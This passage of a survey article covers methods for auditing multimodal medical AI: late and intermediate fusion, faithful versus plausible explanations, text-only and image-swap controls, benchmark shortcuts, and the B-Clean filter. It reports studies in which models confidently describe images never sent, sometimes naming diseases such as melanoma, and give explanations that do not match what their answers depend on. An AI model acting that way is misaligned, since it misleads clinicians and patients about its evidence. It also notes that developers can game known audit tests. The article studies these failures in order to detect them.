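# Auditing the decisions of multimodal AI models in medicine and other high-stakes uses

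## What an audit of a multimodal decision has to establish

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes two or more kinds of input, such as images, text and series of measurements, and gives one output. In medicine, the inputs might be a chest radiograph, a nurse's notes and a day of heart-rate readings, and the output might be a risk of death, an answer to a doctor's question or a draft report. An audit has to establish whether a decision was right, which inputs it depended on, and whether the evidence or reasoning shown to the user produced it. Most published audits concern medicine, though researchers have run some of the same tests on models used for driving and for detecting faults in computer systems.

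### The systems under audit

Predictors turn several records about one patient into a single number, usually a risk. In *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence for Precision Critical Care*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 86 studies of multimodal models in intensive care, 44 of which predicted mortality. Of the 86 studies, 80 used structured data such as vital signs and laboratory results, 54 used text and 28 used images. A typical example is the predictor that Nnamdi, Marteau and colleagues (2026) built for *Tree-of-Evidence*. It takes 24 hourly summaries of vital signs and laboratory values, and radiology reports split into chunks of about three sentences. It also takes findings from the latest chest radiograph and measurements from the latest electrocardiogram as fixed background. Each hourly summary and each chunk is an evidence unit, a piece of input that an auditor can keep or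 remove as a whole.

Predictors differ in where they combine their inputs. Early fusion joins the raw inputs, or features computed from them, before a single model makes the prediction. Late fusion trains a separate model on each kind of input and combines their predictions. Intermediate fusion falls between the two and lets the inputs interact inside one network. Yang and colleagues counted 54 studies that used intermediate fusion, 14 that used early fusion and 9 that used late fusion.

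Late fusion appeals to auditors because it leaves separate numbers to examine. Nnamdi and colleagues add two logits (a logit is the logarithm of the odds), one from the vital signs and one from the notes, and convert the sum to a probability: p = σ(a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the vital signs give a = 0.4 and the notes give b = 1.1, the sum is 1.5 and the risk is 82%. The vital signs alone would have given 60%. However, the radiograph findings and the electrocardiogram enter both streams, so neither logit reflects only one kind of input. Alfattni (2026), in *Advances in Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, rates late fusion as easier to audit but notes that it captures fewer of the fine interactions between inputs. Intermediate fusion provides no such pair of numbers, so the auditor has to run experiments to find out what each input contributed.

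Vision-language models take images and text and answer in text. A user might upload a radiograph and ask whether it shows a collapsed lung. The model replies with a word or a sentence, often after written reasoning called a chain of thought.

Other models write reports or summaries, which contain many statements, any one of which can be wrong. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examines models that summarize doctor–patient dialogues and radiology reports. In one example, a dialogue with a photograph of the patient's eye, the model wrote that the doctor had stressed the need to investigate further, although the dialogue contains no such statement. The same vision-language model can often both write summaries and answer questions, so these models overlap with the question-answering ones.

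### Correctness, dependence and faithfulness

Correctness means something different for each kind of output. A yes-or-no answer about a radiograph is right or wrong against a reference label, which usually comes from a radiologist's report and includes any mistakes in it. A single risk estimate cannot be checked this way, because a patient given a 20% risk of death could survive or die even if the estimate is accurate. The auditor has to check that about 20 in every 100 patients with that estimate die, which requires many patients. Small groups can make such checks impossible. Oprescu, Vindel-Alfageme and colleagues audited a model of COVID-19 mortality in *A practical framework for auditing fairness in medical AI*. They could not measure what share of deaths it caught among patients aged 27 to 59, because nobody of that age in the test set had died. For a written report, the auditor has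 to count omissions as well as false statements.

Let f(x, q) be the model's answer to question q about image x. The answer depends on the image if replacing x with some other image x′ changes the answer, so that f(x′, q) ≠ f(x, q). The choice of x′ matters a great deal, and *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses several: a blank image, a shuffled one, no image at all, and an image chosen to be hard to tell apart from the original. But an answer can depend on the image without depending on the *relevant* part of it. An audit therefore has to test which parts of the image affect the answer and obtain a medical judgement on whether those parts are relevant.

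An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's answer depends on. If the stated reason for an answer is a shadow in the left lung, changing that shadow should change the answer.

An invented case shows how much these can differ. A 68-year-old man arrives at an emergency department short of breath. His chest radiograph shows fluid around the left lung, visible as a blunted corner where the diaphragm meets the chest wall. A two-year-old letter in his file says that a doctor drained fluid from the left side and that some scarring remained. The model receives the radiograph and the letter. A doctor asks it whether the base of the left lung shows fluid, scarring or nothing abnormal, and the correct answer is fluid.

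Suppose a model is given a patient's radiograph and an old letter, answers "fluid", and cites the blunted corner in the radiograph. When the auditor substitutes a healthy person's radiograph, the model still answers "fluid", but deleting the letter changes the answer. The original answer was correct, but the model based it on the letter, so its explanation was false.

Or suppose the model answers "scarring" and cites the letter. Deleting the letter doesn't change the answer, but covering the blunted corner changes it to "nothing abnormal". The decision did depend on the relevant part of the radiograph, but it was wrong, and the explanation named the wrong source.

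The model could also answer "scarring", cite the letter, and actually have relied on it. In that case, removing the letter would change the answer, but no change to the radiograph would. The explanation is faithful because it accurately shows that the model based a wrong answer on outdated evidence, which a doctor can at least act on.

Real systems show these gaps too. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, found that one medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, said Yes to every question it answered, yet was right on 59.7% of the questions about whether a finding was present. A general-purpose model, Mistral-Small-4-119B, changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the researchers replaced the radiograph with one that had the opposite label for the finding, and 13.6% when the replacement had the same label. Its answers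 therefore depended somewhat on the image, but barely on the finding in question. Zafar, Murali and Vashist, in *Beyond Accuracy*, propose measuring how often a model gives one kind of false explanation, in which it describes visual evidence although its answer stays the same whatever the image.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

In the first version of the invented case, a radiologist reading the explanation would probably have approved it, because the corner of the lung really is blunted. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the process by which the model reached its prediction. Nobody can observe a "reasoning process" directly, so audits mostly test a slightly narrower property, whether the inputs that the explanation names are the ones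 that change the output.

An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. The generator writes what people tend to write, and nothing ties its text to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg regard this as possibly the worst case when the stakes are high, because a judge who sees a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending will take it for the model's actual grounds.

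They also warn against inferring that explanations are faithful because users do better with them. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show what the model used. Likewise, a reader study, in which clinicians read the same cases as the model under controlled conditions, can show that explanations help but not that they are faithful.

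Jacovi and Goldberg argue that neither human judgement of an explanation's quality nor reference answers should play any part in testing its faithfulness. People cannot see what the model did (if they could, they would not need the explanation), and an explanation of a wrong decision ought to be as faithful as one of a right decision. An audit still needs radiologists to say whether the answer was correct and which region of the image was relevant, but the faithfulness test should not rely on their opinion.

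What such a test can establish is a harder matter. Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the existing tests and leave open whether they are sound:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

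At least two of these assumptions are doubtful for multimodal models. Agreement in predictions is evidence of agreement in reasoning only if the cases are varied enough to tell the candidates apart. In one block of 452 questions in the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, every finding is present, so a perfect reader of radiographs and a model that always answers Yes would give identical answers. The independence assumption is weaker still, since the usual reason for combining inputs is that they interact. Nnamdi and colleagues give the example of a fall in blood oxygen, which means something different once a radiology report mentions fluid in the lungs. Tests that remove the selected evidence, or keep only that evidence, depend to some degree on the independence assumption.

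Strict faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information, and for any explanation method someone will find an input where it misleads. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task and range of inputs. A medical model's accuracy evidently does not show how faithful its explanations are. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) changed text and images in chest radiograph questions for six models and found that high answer accuracy did not guarantee a faithful explanation.

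### Evidence inside and outside the patient's record

A sentence in a draft report may rest on the patient's records or on general medical knowledge. "The effusion is new since March" needs support from this patient's images and notes, while "An effusion of this size usually calls for a needle sample" needs a guideline or a study. Some systems retrieve such sources from an outside collection while they write. Yan and colleagues point out that this retrieval ties the text to external knowledge but does not trace any statement back to the patient's own documents.

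For evidence from the record, the auditor checks whether the passage exists, whether it belongs to this patient and whether it was available when the decision had to be made. In an example from Alfattni, a model fails the timing check because its input includes the final radiology report, which already contains the diagnosis the model is supposed to "predict" from the same examination. For outside evidence, the auditor checks whether the source is sound and current, and whether it applies to a patient like this one. If a model misreads a scan but cites a correct guideline, its decision passes the check on outside evidence but still fails the check on the record.

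### What each procedure needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can access. Black-box access lets the auditor design inputs, run the system and see the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an answer. White-box access gives full access to the model, including its weights, activations (the intermediate numbers inside the network) and gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in the input. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

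Researchers disagree about how much access an audit requires. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it works for any model and yields evidence about how the actual system behaves. Casper and colleagues, writing some months earlier, stress that auditors with only this access cannot test every possible input, that their results depend on which inputs they think of, and that a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

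Black-box access can show more about what a multimodal decision depends on than this dispute might suggest. An auditor can swap a radiograph and see directly whether the answer changes, using only the model's outputs. Examining attention weights, which set how much the model draws on each part of its input while producing a word, requires access to internals, and Alfattni cautions that maps of these weights are not causal explanations by themselves. Methods that use internals can also depend on comparing outputs. *Mirage Probes* (2026) trains a detector to look inside vision-language models for signs that an answer did not come from the image, but it labels the training data by comparing outputs with and without the image. Black-box tests of dependence do require the freedom to change inputs, so a hospital's log of past decisions can support a check of correctness but provides little evidence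 about dependence.

| Procedure | What the auditor needs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score outputs against a reference | Outputs; reference labels or expert readers | Correctness |
| Text-only control: ask the same question without the image | Outputs | Dependence: does the question need the image at all? |
| Image swap: substitute another patient's image | Outputs; images with known labels | Dependence on the image and on the finding |
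| Occlusion: cover a region of the image | Outputs; expert readers to mark the relevant region | Dependence on that region |
| Remove one type of input from the finished model | Outputs, preferably probabilities | Dependence on that type of input |
| Retrain without one type of input | Training data and code | Correctness: does the input improve predictions? |
| Search for a small set of evidence that reproduces the decision, as Nnamdi and colleagues do | Probabilities; training data for the component that ranks the evidence | Dependence |
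| Trace sentences to sources, as Yan and colleagues do | Attention weights | Likely origin of each sentence; a hint of dependence |
| Check retrieved passages against the statement | Outputs with their sources; expert readers | Correctness of the support |
| Compare written reasoning with the effect of changed inputs, as Moll and colleagues do | Outputs, including the reasoning | Faithfulness |
| Group errors by image feature or type of patient | Outputs for many patients; training data to find the cause | Correctness across groups |
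| Reader study | Outputs; expert readers | Correctness beside clinicians; usefulness of explanations |

Labels for an auditor's level of access vary, which makes audit reports harder to compare. Casper and colleagues count probabilities as grey-box information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes four levels of assurance for general AI systems, puts logits and written reasoning in its lowest level, under black-box access. It is safer for an audit to list what the auditor received.

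### Who carries out the audit

Developers have the widest access to their models and the most to lose from a bad result. Casper and colleagues reported that, as of January 2024, developers did most evaluations of proprietary or unreleased systems and disclosed their methods selectively, while the outside auditors they invited mostly got black-box access. A hospital that buys a model has its own patients' records and clinicians who can read the cases, but it often sees only the model's outputs. Regulators audit for compliance with the law, and the legal duties in force determine what they can demand.

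How outside researchers audit a model depends on what they can access. Lotfinia and colleagues chose open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, and recruited three radiologists to read the same images. For closed models, researchers have to rely on outputs, as Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, a study of medical reasoning in systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Outsiders often have less to work with when they audit hospital predictors. Of the 86 intensive-care studies that Yang and colleagues reviewed, 34 shared their code, and 8 tested the model on an external set of patients.

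## Testing whether the questions can be answered without the image

The text-only control is the easiest way to check whether a model's answers depend on the image. The auditor asks the same model the same questions again, with the same wording but no image, and compares the answers. If accuracy barely falls, the original score is weak evidence that the model reads images. The auditor should report whether the model received the text alone or with a blank picture, because it may respond differently to the two.

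### Counting what changes

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define the mirage score as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them, expressed as a percentage. A model that gets 72% of questions right with images and 54% without them has a mirage score of 75%.

In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare the runs with and without the image question by question. Each question has one of four outcomes: the model is right both times (a share p₁₁ of the questions), only with the image (p₁₀), only without it (p₀₁), or neither time (p₀₀). Accuracy is p₁₁ + p₁₀ with the image and p₁₁ + p₀₁ without it. The net image effect is the difference, p₁₀ − p₀₁.

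Suppose two invented models each answer 100 questions about radiographs:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 50 | 35 |
| Right only with the image | 20 | 35 |
| Right only without the image | 5 | 20 |
| Wrong both times | 25 | 10 |
| Accuracy with the image | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy without the image | 55% | 55% |
| Net image effect | +15 points | +15 points |
| Mirage score | 79% | 79% |

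The two models have identical summary numbers but behave very differently. Adding the image changes whether the answer is correct on 25 questions for Model A and 55 for Model B. On 20 of those 55, Model B would have been right from the text alone but is wrong with the image, and a doctor would want to know about those errors.

Xun and colleagues found a real case of this when they tested 20 models on 2,579 illustrated questions from Japanese licensing examinations for 11 health professions. The net image effect for Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, was only +0.3 points. But 8.3% of its answers were right only with the image and 8.0% only without it, so removing the image changed whether the model was right on about one question in six. Some of those changes could be noise if the model's answers vary from run to run, which a second run with the image would show. On questions whose answer options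 were pictures, the medical models as a group scored no better than chance, which suggests they were mostly working from the text.

General-purpose models gained much more from the image. In the GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 families, 22% to 28% of answers were right only with the image, and under 6% were right only without it.

The gain depended heavily on the examination. Among proprietary models, it was 5.7 points on questions for physicians and 39.8 on questions for public health nurses. Physicians' questions often show a scan beside a written case history, and the history can be enough to answer them. Proprietary models still got 68.1% of the questions with radiology images right after Xun and colleagues removed the images. Nearly all the illustrated questions for public health nurses involve charts, tables or chemical structures, whose content the text does not repeat. The exact size of the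 39.8-point gain is uncertain because it appears to rest on only 36 questions, since every accuracy reported for that profession is a multiple of 1/36. Still, a model's result on one examination is weak evidence of how much it uses images on another.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

Besides measuring accuracy, the auditor can read what the model writes when there is no image. Asadi and colleagues call an answer a mirage if it describes an absent image without expressing doubt. To measure how often this happens, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions, 10 in each of 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to number plates. They sent the questions, without images or further instructions, to models including GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

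On average, the models gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time. When asked what tissue a histology slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with textbook detail. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models.

These rates depend on an automated judge, GPT-5, which checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. Every response that did neither counted as a mirage, so a confident answer from general knowledge would count even if it described no image. Asadi and colleagues reduced this risk by adding "Answer based on the image" to questions that people could read as general.

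In medicine, the invented images tended to show disease. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini-3-Pro that a medical image was attached when none was, and asked it to describe the image and give a diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was among the most common results, but more of the answers named a disease, and the frequent ones included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could get such an answer.

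The same team then measured mirage scores for four models on six benchmarks: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (expert medical questions), MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), and Video-MMMU and Video-MME (video). The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical ones were towards the top of that range.

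Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. Some of their own counts contradict this. In a later experiment, Gemini-3-Pro answered 32% of MicroVQA questions correctly without images (335 of 1,042), compared with 68.8% when it had them, so the images added about 37 points. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. Either way, the averages hide large differences between models.

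Their most striking result concerns ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, it beat every leading multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

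The text model's result shows that ReXVQA's questions and options contain enough regularities for a model to beat radiologists without seeing the X-rays. A high score on ReXVQA therefore can't by itself establish that a model reads X-rays. The comparison with radiologists is unfair, though, because the text model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, and the result doesn't show that it knows any radiology.

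### Why a model might learn to ignore the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best one that uses it, and the difference is

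I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. This difference is the information that the image adds once the question is known.

Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the two answers are equally common, ignoring the image raises an ideal model's average loss by 1 bit per question. If 95% of the answers are "no", it raises the loss by only about 0.29 bits, so training penalizes the shortcut much less. Ordinary training data also contain no questions with missing images, so training doesn't reward a model for pointing out that an image is missing. This argument concerns ideal models and shows only that ignoring the image can add little to the loss. Experiments are still needed to measure how much a given model ignores it.

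Ahmed and colleagues tried to fix the second problem by training models to decline when the image was blank or wrong. Across 15 training runs on 10 models, the share of mirages on such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. But the training also made the models sometimes decline when the image was valid. One model did so on 3.5–25% of valid images, depending on the random seed.

### Where the clues come from

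The wording of a surgical question can hint at its answer. "What action is the bipolar performing?" names an instrument that surgeons use mainly to seal tissue with an electric current, so a model can guess the action without looking at the image. *SurgCheck* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs such questions with rewritten ones about the same frames from gallbladder operations. The rewritten questions have the same correct answers but replace the instrument's name with a neutral description, such as the tool in the operator's right hand or the one inside a red box.

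Five models trained on the original wording each lost between 3.7 and 8.0 points of accuracy on the rewritten questions. The researchers also ran one of them, LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, without images. On the original questions about actions, it scored 79.4 with the image and 72.6 without it, but it scored only 29.7 on the rewritten questions with the image. On questions about the structure an instrument was acting on, the three scores were 52.6, 47.8 and 36.9.

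Shin and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that the models rely on shortcuts in language. That seems fair for the text-only result, but rewriting the questions changed more than the clue. The models had never trained on the new phrasing, and they now had to find the right tool before they could say what it was doing. The fall from 79.4 to 29.7 probably reflects both of these difficulties as well as the lost clue. Four models tested without surgical training had low scores before the rewriting, between 18% and 28%, and their scores changed little after it. Three lost up to 3.4 points and one gained slightly.

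Answer options can also give the answer away. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited 7,706 questions from six medical benchmarks. Across 13 configurations of open models, accuracy averaged 62.6% with the image, question text and answer options, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. One clue was that the correct option was sometimes longer or more specific than the others. When the researchers evened out the option lengths in 306 questions without changing the correct answer, accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

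Text printed in an image can also give away the answer. A text-only control cannot catch this, because removing the image removes the printed text too. A model that only read a diagnosis printed on a scan would appear to need the scan. Wang and colleagues found 65 questions with a high risk of this kind of leak and judged only 15 of them directly repairable. They did not measure how much the leaks raised scores. Arrows and circles drawn on images create a similar problem. When the researchers erased such marks in 200 questions, some models lost between 3 and 4 points. An auditor needs to inspect the images for printed words and marks as well as run the questions without the images.

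Benchmark builders often screen their questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with asking GPT-5.1 the same questions without mentioning the missing image. The model was less accurate when asked to guess on all three benchmarks they tried. Across MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, it did worse when asked to guess in 23, better in 5, and the same in 2. Screening this way can therefore underestimate how many questions a model can answer without the image.

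Why this happens is unclear. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model behaving as though it had an image draws on patterns that it doesn't use when it is explicitly guessing, though they describe this as an inference. *Mirage Probes* proposes a related hypothesis that some answers given without an image come directly from the question's wording, while others come from a false image represented inside the network. Its detectors worked best on VQA-RAD, where the questions give away little. The best type of detector was right 96% to 97% of the time on that dataset, compared with 71% to 76% on MedXpertQA. If the hypothesis is right, removing clues from the wording would not prevent the answers that come from a false image. But the detectors' training labels rest on a rule of thumb, and nobody has yet confirmed the two mechanisms by intervening on them.

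### Filtering out the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure, B-Clean, to make existing benchmarks fairer. The auditor runs every model under comparison without the images and removes any question that at least one model gets right. The auditor can also train a text-only model on the removed questions and any training set, then remove the questions that model can answer. The models then answer the remaining questions with the images restored.

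The researchers applied the basic version to three models and three benchmarks, and it removed about three quarters of the questions each time:

| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 accuracy, before → after | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
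| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first everywhere, while the other two swapped places on MMMU-Pro and MedXpertQA-MM.

The share of questions that need no image may be lower than three quarters, because a model can get a five-option question right by luck one time in five. If three models guessed at random and independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of such questions, and B-Clean would remove all of those.

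The filter itself also causes part of the fall in accuracy. A model that gave the same answers with and without images would score zero on the remaining questions, because B-Clean would have removed every one it got right. This may be why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from random guessing on MicroVQA. Asadi and colleagues warn that the new scores are not absolute measures and apply only to the models used in the filtering.

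Wang and colleagues repaired some questions and removed others to build their own set of 1,000, also called MedQA-MM. Without the image, models answer 5.2% correctly, far below the 20% expected by chance on five-option questions, which suggests that the selection favoured questions on which models guess wrong. Models score 26.6% with the full input and slightly higher, 28.5%, without the question text. Wang and colleagues describe the set as "shortcut-mitigated" rather than free of shortcuts.

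### Driving scenes

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) ran the same control on questions about road scenes. Their benchmark, DriveBench, tests 12 vision-language models under 17 conditions: clean images, 15 kinds of damage such as fog or a failed camera, and a black image that leaves the model with only the text. Damage to the images made little difference for most models, but human accuracy fell substantially, which shows that the damage hid useful information.

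On multiple-choice questions about how a nearby vehicle or pedestrian was moving, GPT-4o scored 59.0% with clean images and 59.5% with black ones. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 50.0% both times. It answered "going ahead" under every kind of image damage, whatever the picture showed. Other models scored much lower with black images, with Qwen2-VL 72B falling from 60.0% to 23.5%. People scored 93.3% with clean images.

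The questions helped the models guess because they include the camera's name and the object's position in the picture. A car at a given position in a given camera's view is usually doing one particular thing. Guessing was even easier in the original dataset, DriveLM, where "going straight" was the right answer to about 78.6% of the questions about the car's own next movement. Xie and colleagues resampled the questions to even out the answers.

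On the resampled questions about the car's own movement, the models that Xie and colleagues report in detail scored between 23.0% and 36.5% with clean images, compared with 25% for chance. Removing the images changed the scores little on average, but they were already so close to chance that they had almost no room to fall. A model must score clearly above chance with images before a small drop without them is evidence that it ignores them.

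### Default answers and the mix of labels

A model tested without an image still has to answer, and its default answer can determine its mirage score. For example, a hypothetical model might be right 80% of the time with images, whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", but always answer "no" without them. Its score would then vary with the share of correct answers that are "no", even though its behavior stayed the same. The score would be 63% (50/80) if half the correct answers were "no", 100% if 80% were, and 25% if 20% were.

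*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) shows that such defaults can be strong even when the image is present. The study tested six open models on yes-or-no questions about driving in bad weather. PaliGemma 3B and SmolVLM 2.2B both scored 66.7%. PaliGemma was about equally accurate whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". SmolVLM got 85.8% right when the answer was "no" but only 43.8% when it was "yes", so it would miss many hazards that PaliGemma would report. Moondream 2B did better when the answer was "yes" (76.0%) than when it was "no" (46.5%), and had the lowest overall score, 60.1%. If 80% of the correct answers had been "yes", Moondream would have scored about 70%, ahead of PaliGemma at 67% and SmolVLM at 52%.

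A model may also decline to answer when it has no image. As a control, *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave Gemma-4-12B the question and camera details without the image. On 2,991 questions that the original images were sufficient to answer, the model abstained 2,884 times and got 3.3% right. The paper concludes that the wording and camera details do not make its benchmark trivially solvable for a model not trained on its questions. But a model that declines might still be able to guess correctly, and the text-only model that beat radiologists on ReXVQA suggests that training on the questions might improve those guesses. In the JMed48k study, some GPT-5 models also declined a small share of questions without the images, and Xun and colleagues ran a separate test that forced them to guess.

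A doctor would want a model that has received no image to decline to answer. But declining makes the control harder to interpret, because it lowers accuracy without images even if the model reads images no better than before. An auditor should report declined answers separately, give accuracy for each correct label, and compare the runs with and without images to a rule that always picks the most common answer.

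Even a large fall in accuracy when the image is removed doesn't show that the model used the relevant finding, since it may have used only a sign of which hospital took the scan. Removing the image also doesn't show which input the model would follow if the image and the text disagreed. Lotfinia and colleagues ran text-only controls in their chest radiograph audit too, but to test whether the model depended on the finding, they had to give it a different patient's image.

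## Changing the image while the question stays the same

In an image swap, the model still receives a real medical image, so it has less reason to decline to answer or give a default answer than when the image is missing.

The auditor has to control what the replacement image shows. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) used random replacements in 21 combinations of model and dataset, and 61.9% of the yes-or-no answers stayed the same. Much of that agreement could be coincidence. The models said yes to 48.7% of the questions with the right image and 29.4% with a random one, and two unrelated sets of answers with those rates would agree about 51% of the time (0.487 × 0.294 + 0.513 × 0.706). A random image also sometimes has the same correct answer as the original, so the model's answer should stay the same. Lotfinia and colleagues dealt with this by choosing each replacement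 according to its label.

### The questions and the controls

Their audit put 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs to eight systems. The questions come from three collections built on MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of radiographs and reports from a Boston hospital:

- 1,400 questions ask whether a finding is present. For each of 13 findings, 50 radiographs show it and 50 don't. Another 100 radiographs are normal, and the question is whether they show any acute abnormality.
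- 452 questions ask about findings that radiologists had marked with a box. The finding is present in every case.
- 696 questions quote a sentence from a report and ask whether it describes the radiograph accurately. In 576 of them, the sentence contains a deliberate error.

Five of the systems are multimodal: three general-purpose models (Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and Mistral-Small-4-119B) and two medical ones (MedGemma-1.5-4B and LLaVA-Med-7B). MedGemma-27B-text and DeepSeek-R1-7B are text-only controls. The vision-only control, RAD-DINO, is an image encoder with a simple classifier for each finding. It never receives the question's wording, so its answers show what test results to expect from a system that certainly uses the image.

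### Two swaps and the rates they give

The same-label swap replaces a radiograph that shows pneumonia, say, with another patient's radiograph that also shows pneumonia. The opposite-label swap uses a radiograph without pneumonia. Lotfinia and colleagues calculated two percentages from the questions about findings, counting only those that the system had answered correctly with the original radiograph:

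- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of these correct answers that stay the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that change after the opposite-label swap.

A perfect reader would score 100 on both if the labels were perfect too. The OFR can be misleading on its own, because some answers change whenever the image changes, whatever the new image shows. The swap premium subtracts those changes:

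swap premium = OFR − (100 − UAR).

MedGemma-1.5-4B answered 1,249 of these questions correctly. The opposite-label swap changed 53.5% of those answers, about 668, and the same-label swap changed 23.9%, about 299. The swap premium is the difference between the two rates, 29.6 percentage points.

A model that gives the same answer to every question has a swap premium of zero. If it always says Yes, neither swap changes its answers, so its UAR is 100, its OFR is 0, and the premium is 0 − (100 − 100) = 0. A model that picks Yes or No at random with equal probability also scores about zero, because each swap changes about half of its answers. Both results hold regardless of what share of the questions have the answer Yes, so the swap premium avoids the problem that default answers cause in text-only controls.

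The premium also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 100 on the replacement radiographs. Each question has one replacement with the finding and one without it. Sensitivity is the percentage of radiographs with the finding that get a Yes, and specificity is the percentage without it that get a No. MedGemma-1.5-4B's premium of 29.6 means that its sensitivity and specificity average 64.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

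### The three groups of systems

Before running the opposite-label swap, Lotfinia and colleagues fixed a rule for sorting the systems. Under this rule, a system uses the image if the 95% confidence interval for its premium lies above zero, ignores the image if its OFR is exactly 0 and its UAR exactly 100, and is unstable otherwise.

| System | UAR | OFR | Swap premium | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
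| RAD-DINO (vision only) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores image |

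Gemma's premium differs slightly from what the formula gives, because it covers only the questions that Gemma answered under all three conditions.

The "uses image" category has a low threshold. The four systems in it kept 40% to 52% of their originally correct answers when the radiograph was replaced with one that had the opposite label, which made those answers wrong.

"Unstable" is a slightly odd label for Mistral, which answered No to more than 90% of the questions about findings and seldom changed its answer. But a model is classed as ignoring the image only if its answers never change, so even a system that changed one answer in a thousand would probably count as unstable.

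The researchers also asked 1,380 questions about images from CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital. All eight systems fell into the same groups as before, though this was guaranteed for the text-only controls. Premiums for the image users ranged from 26.3 to 51.5, and Mistral's was 0.8. RAD-DINO, whose classifiers had been trained on other CheXpert images, had the highest premium.

### Accuracy where the radiograph is necessary

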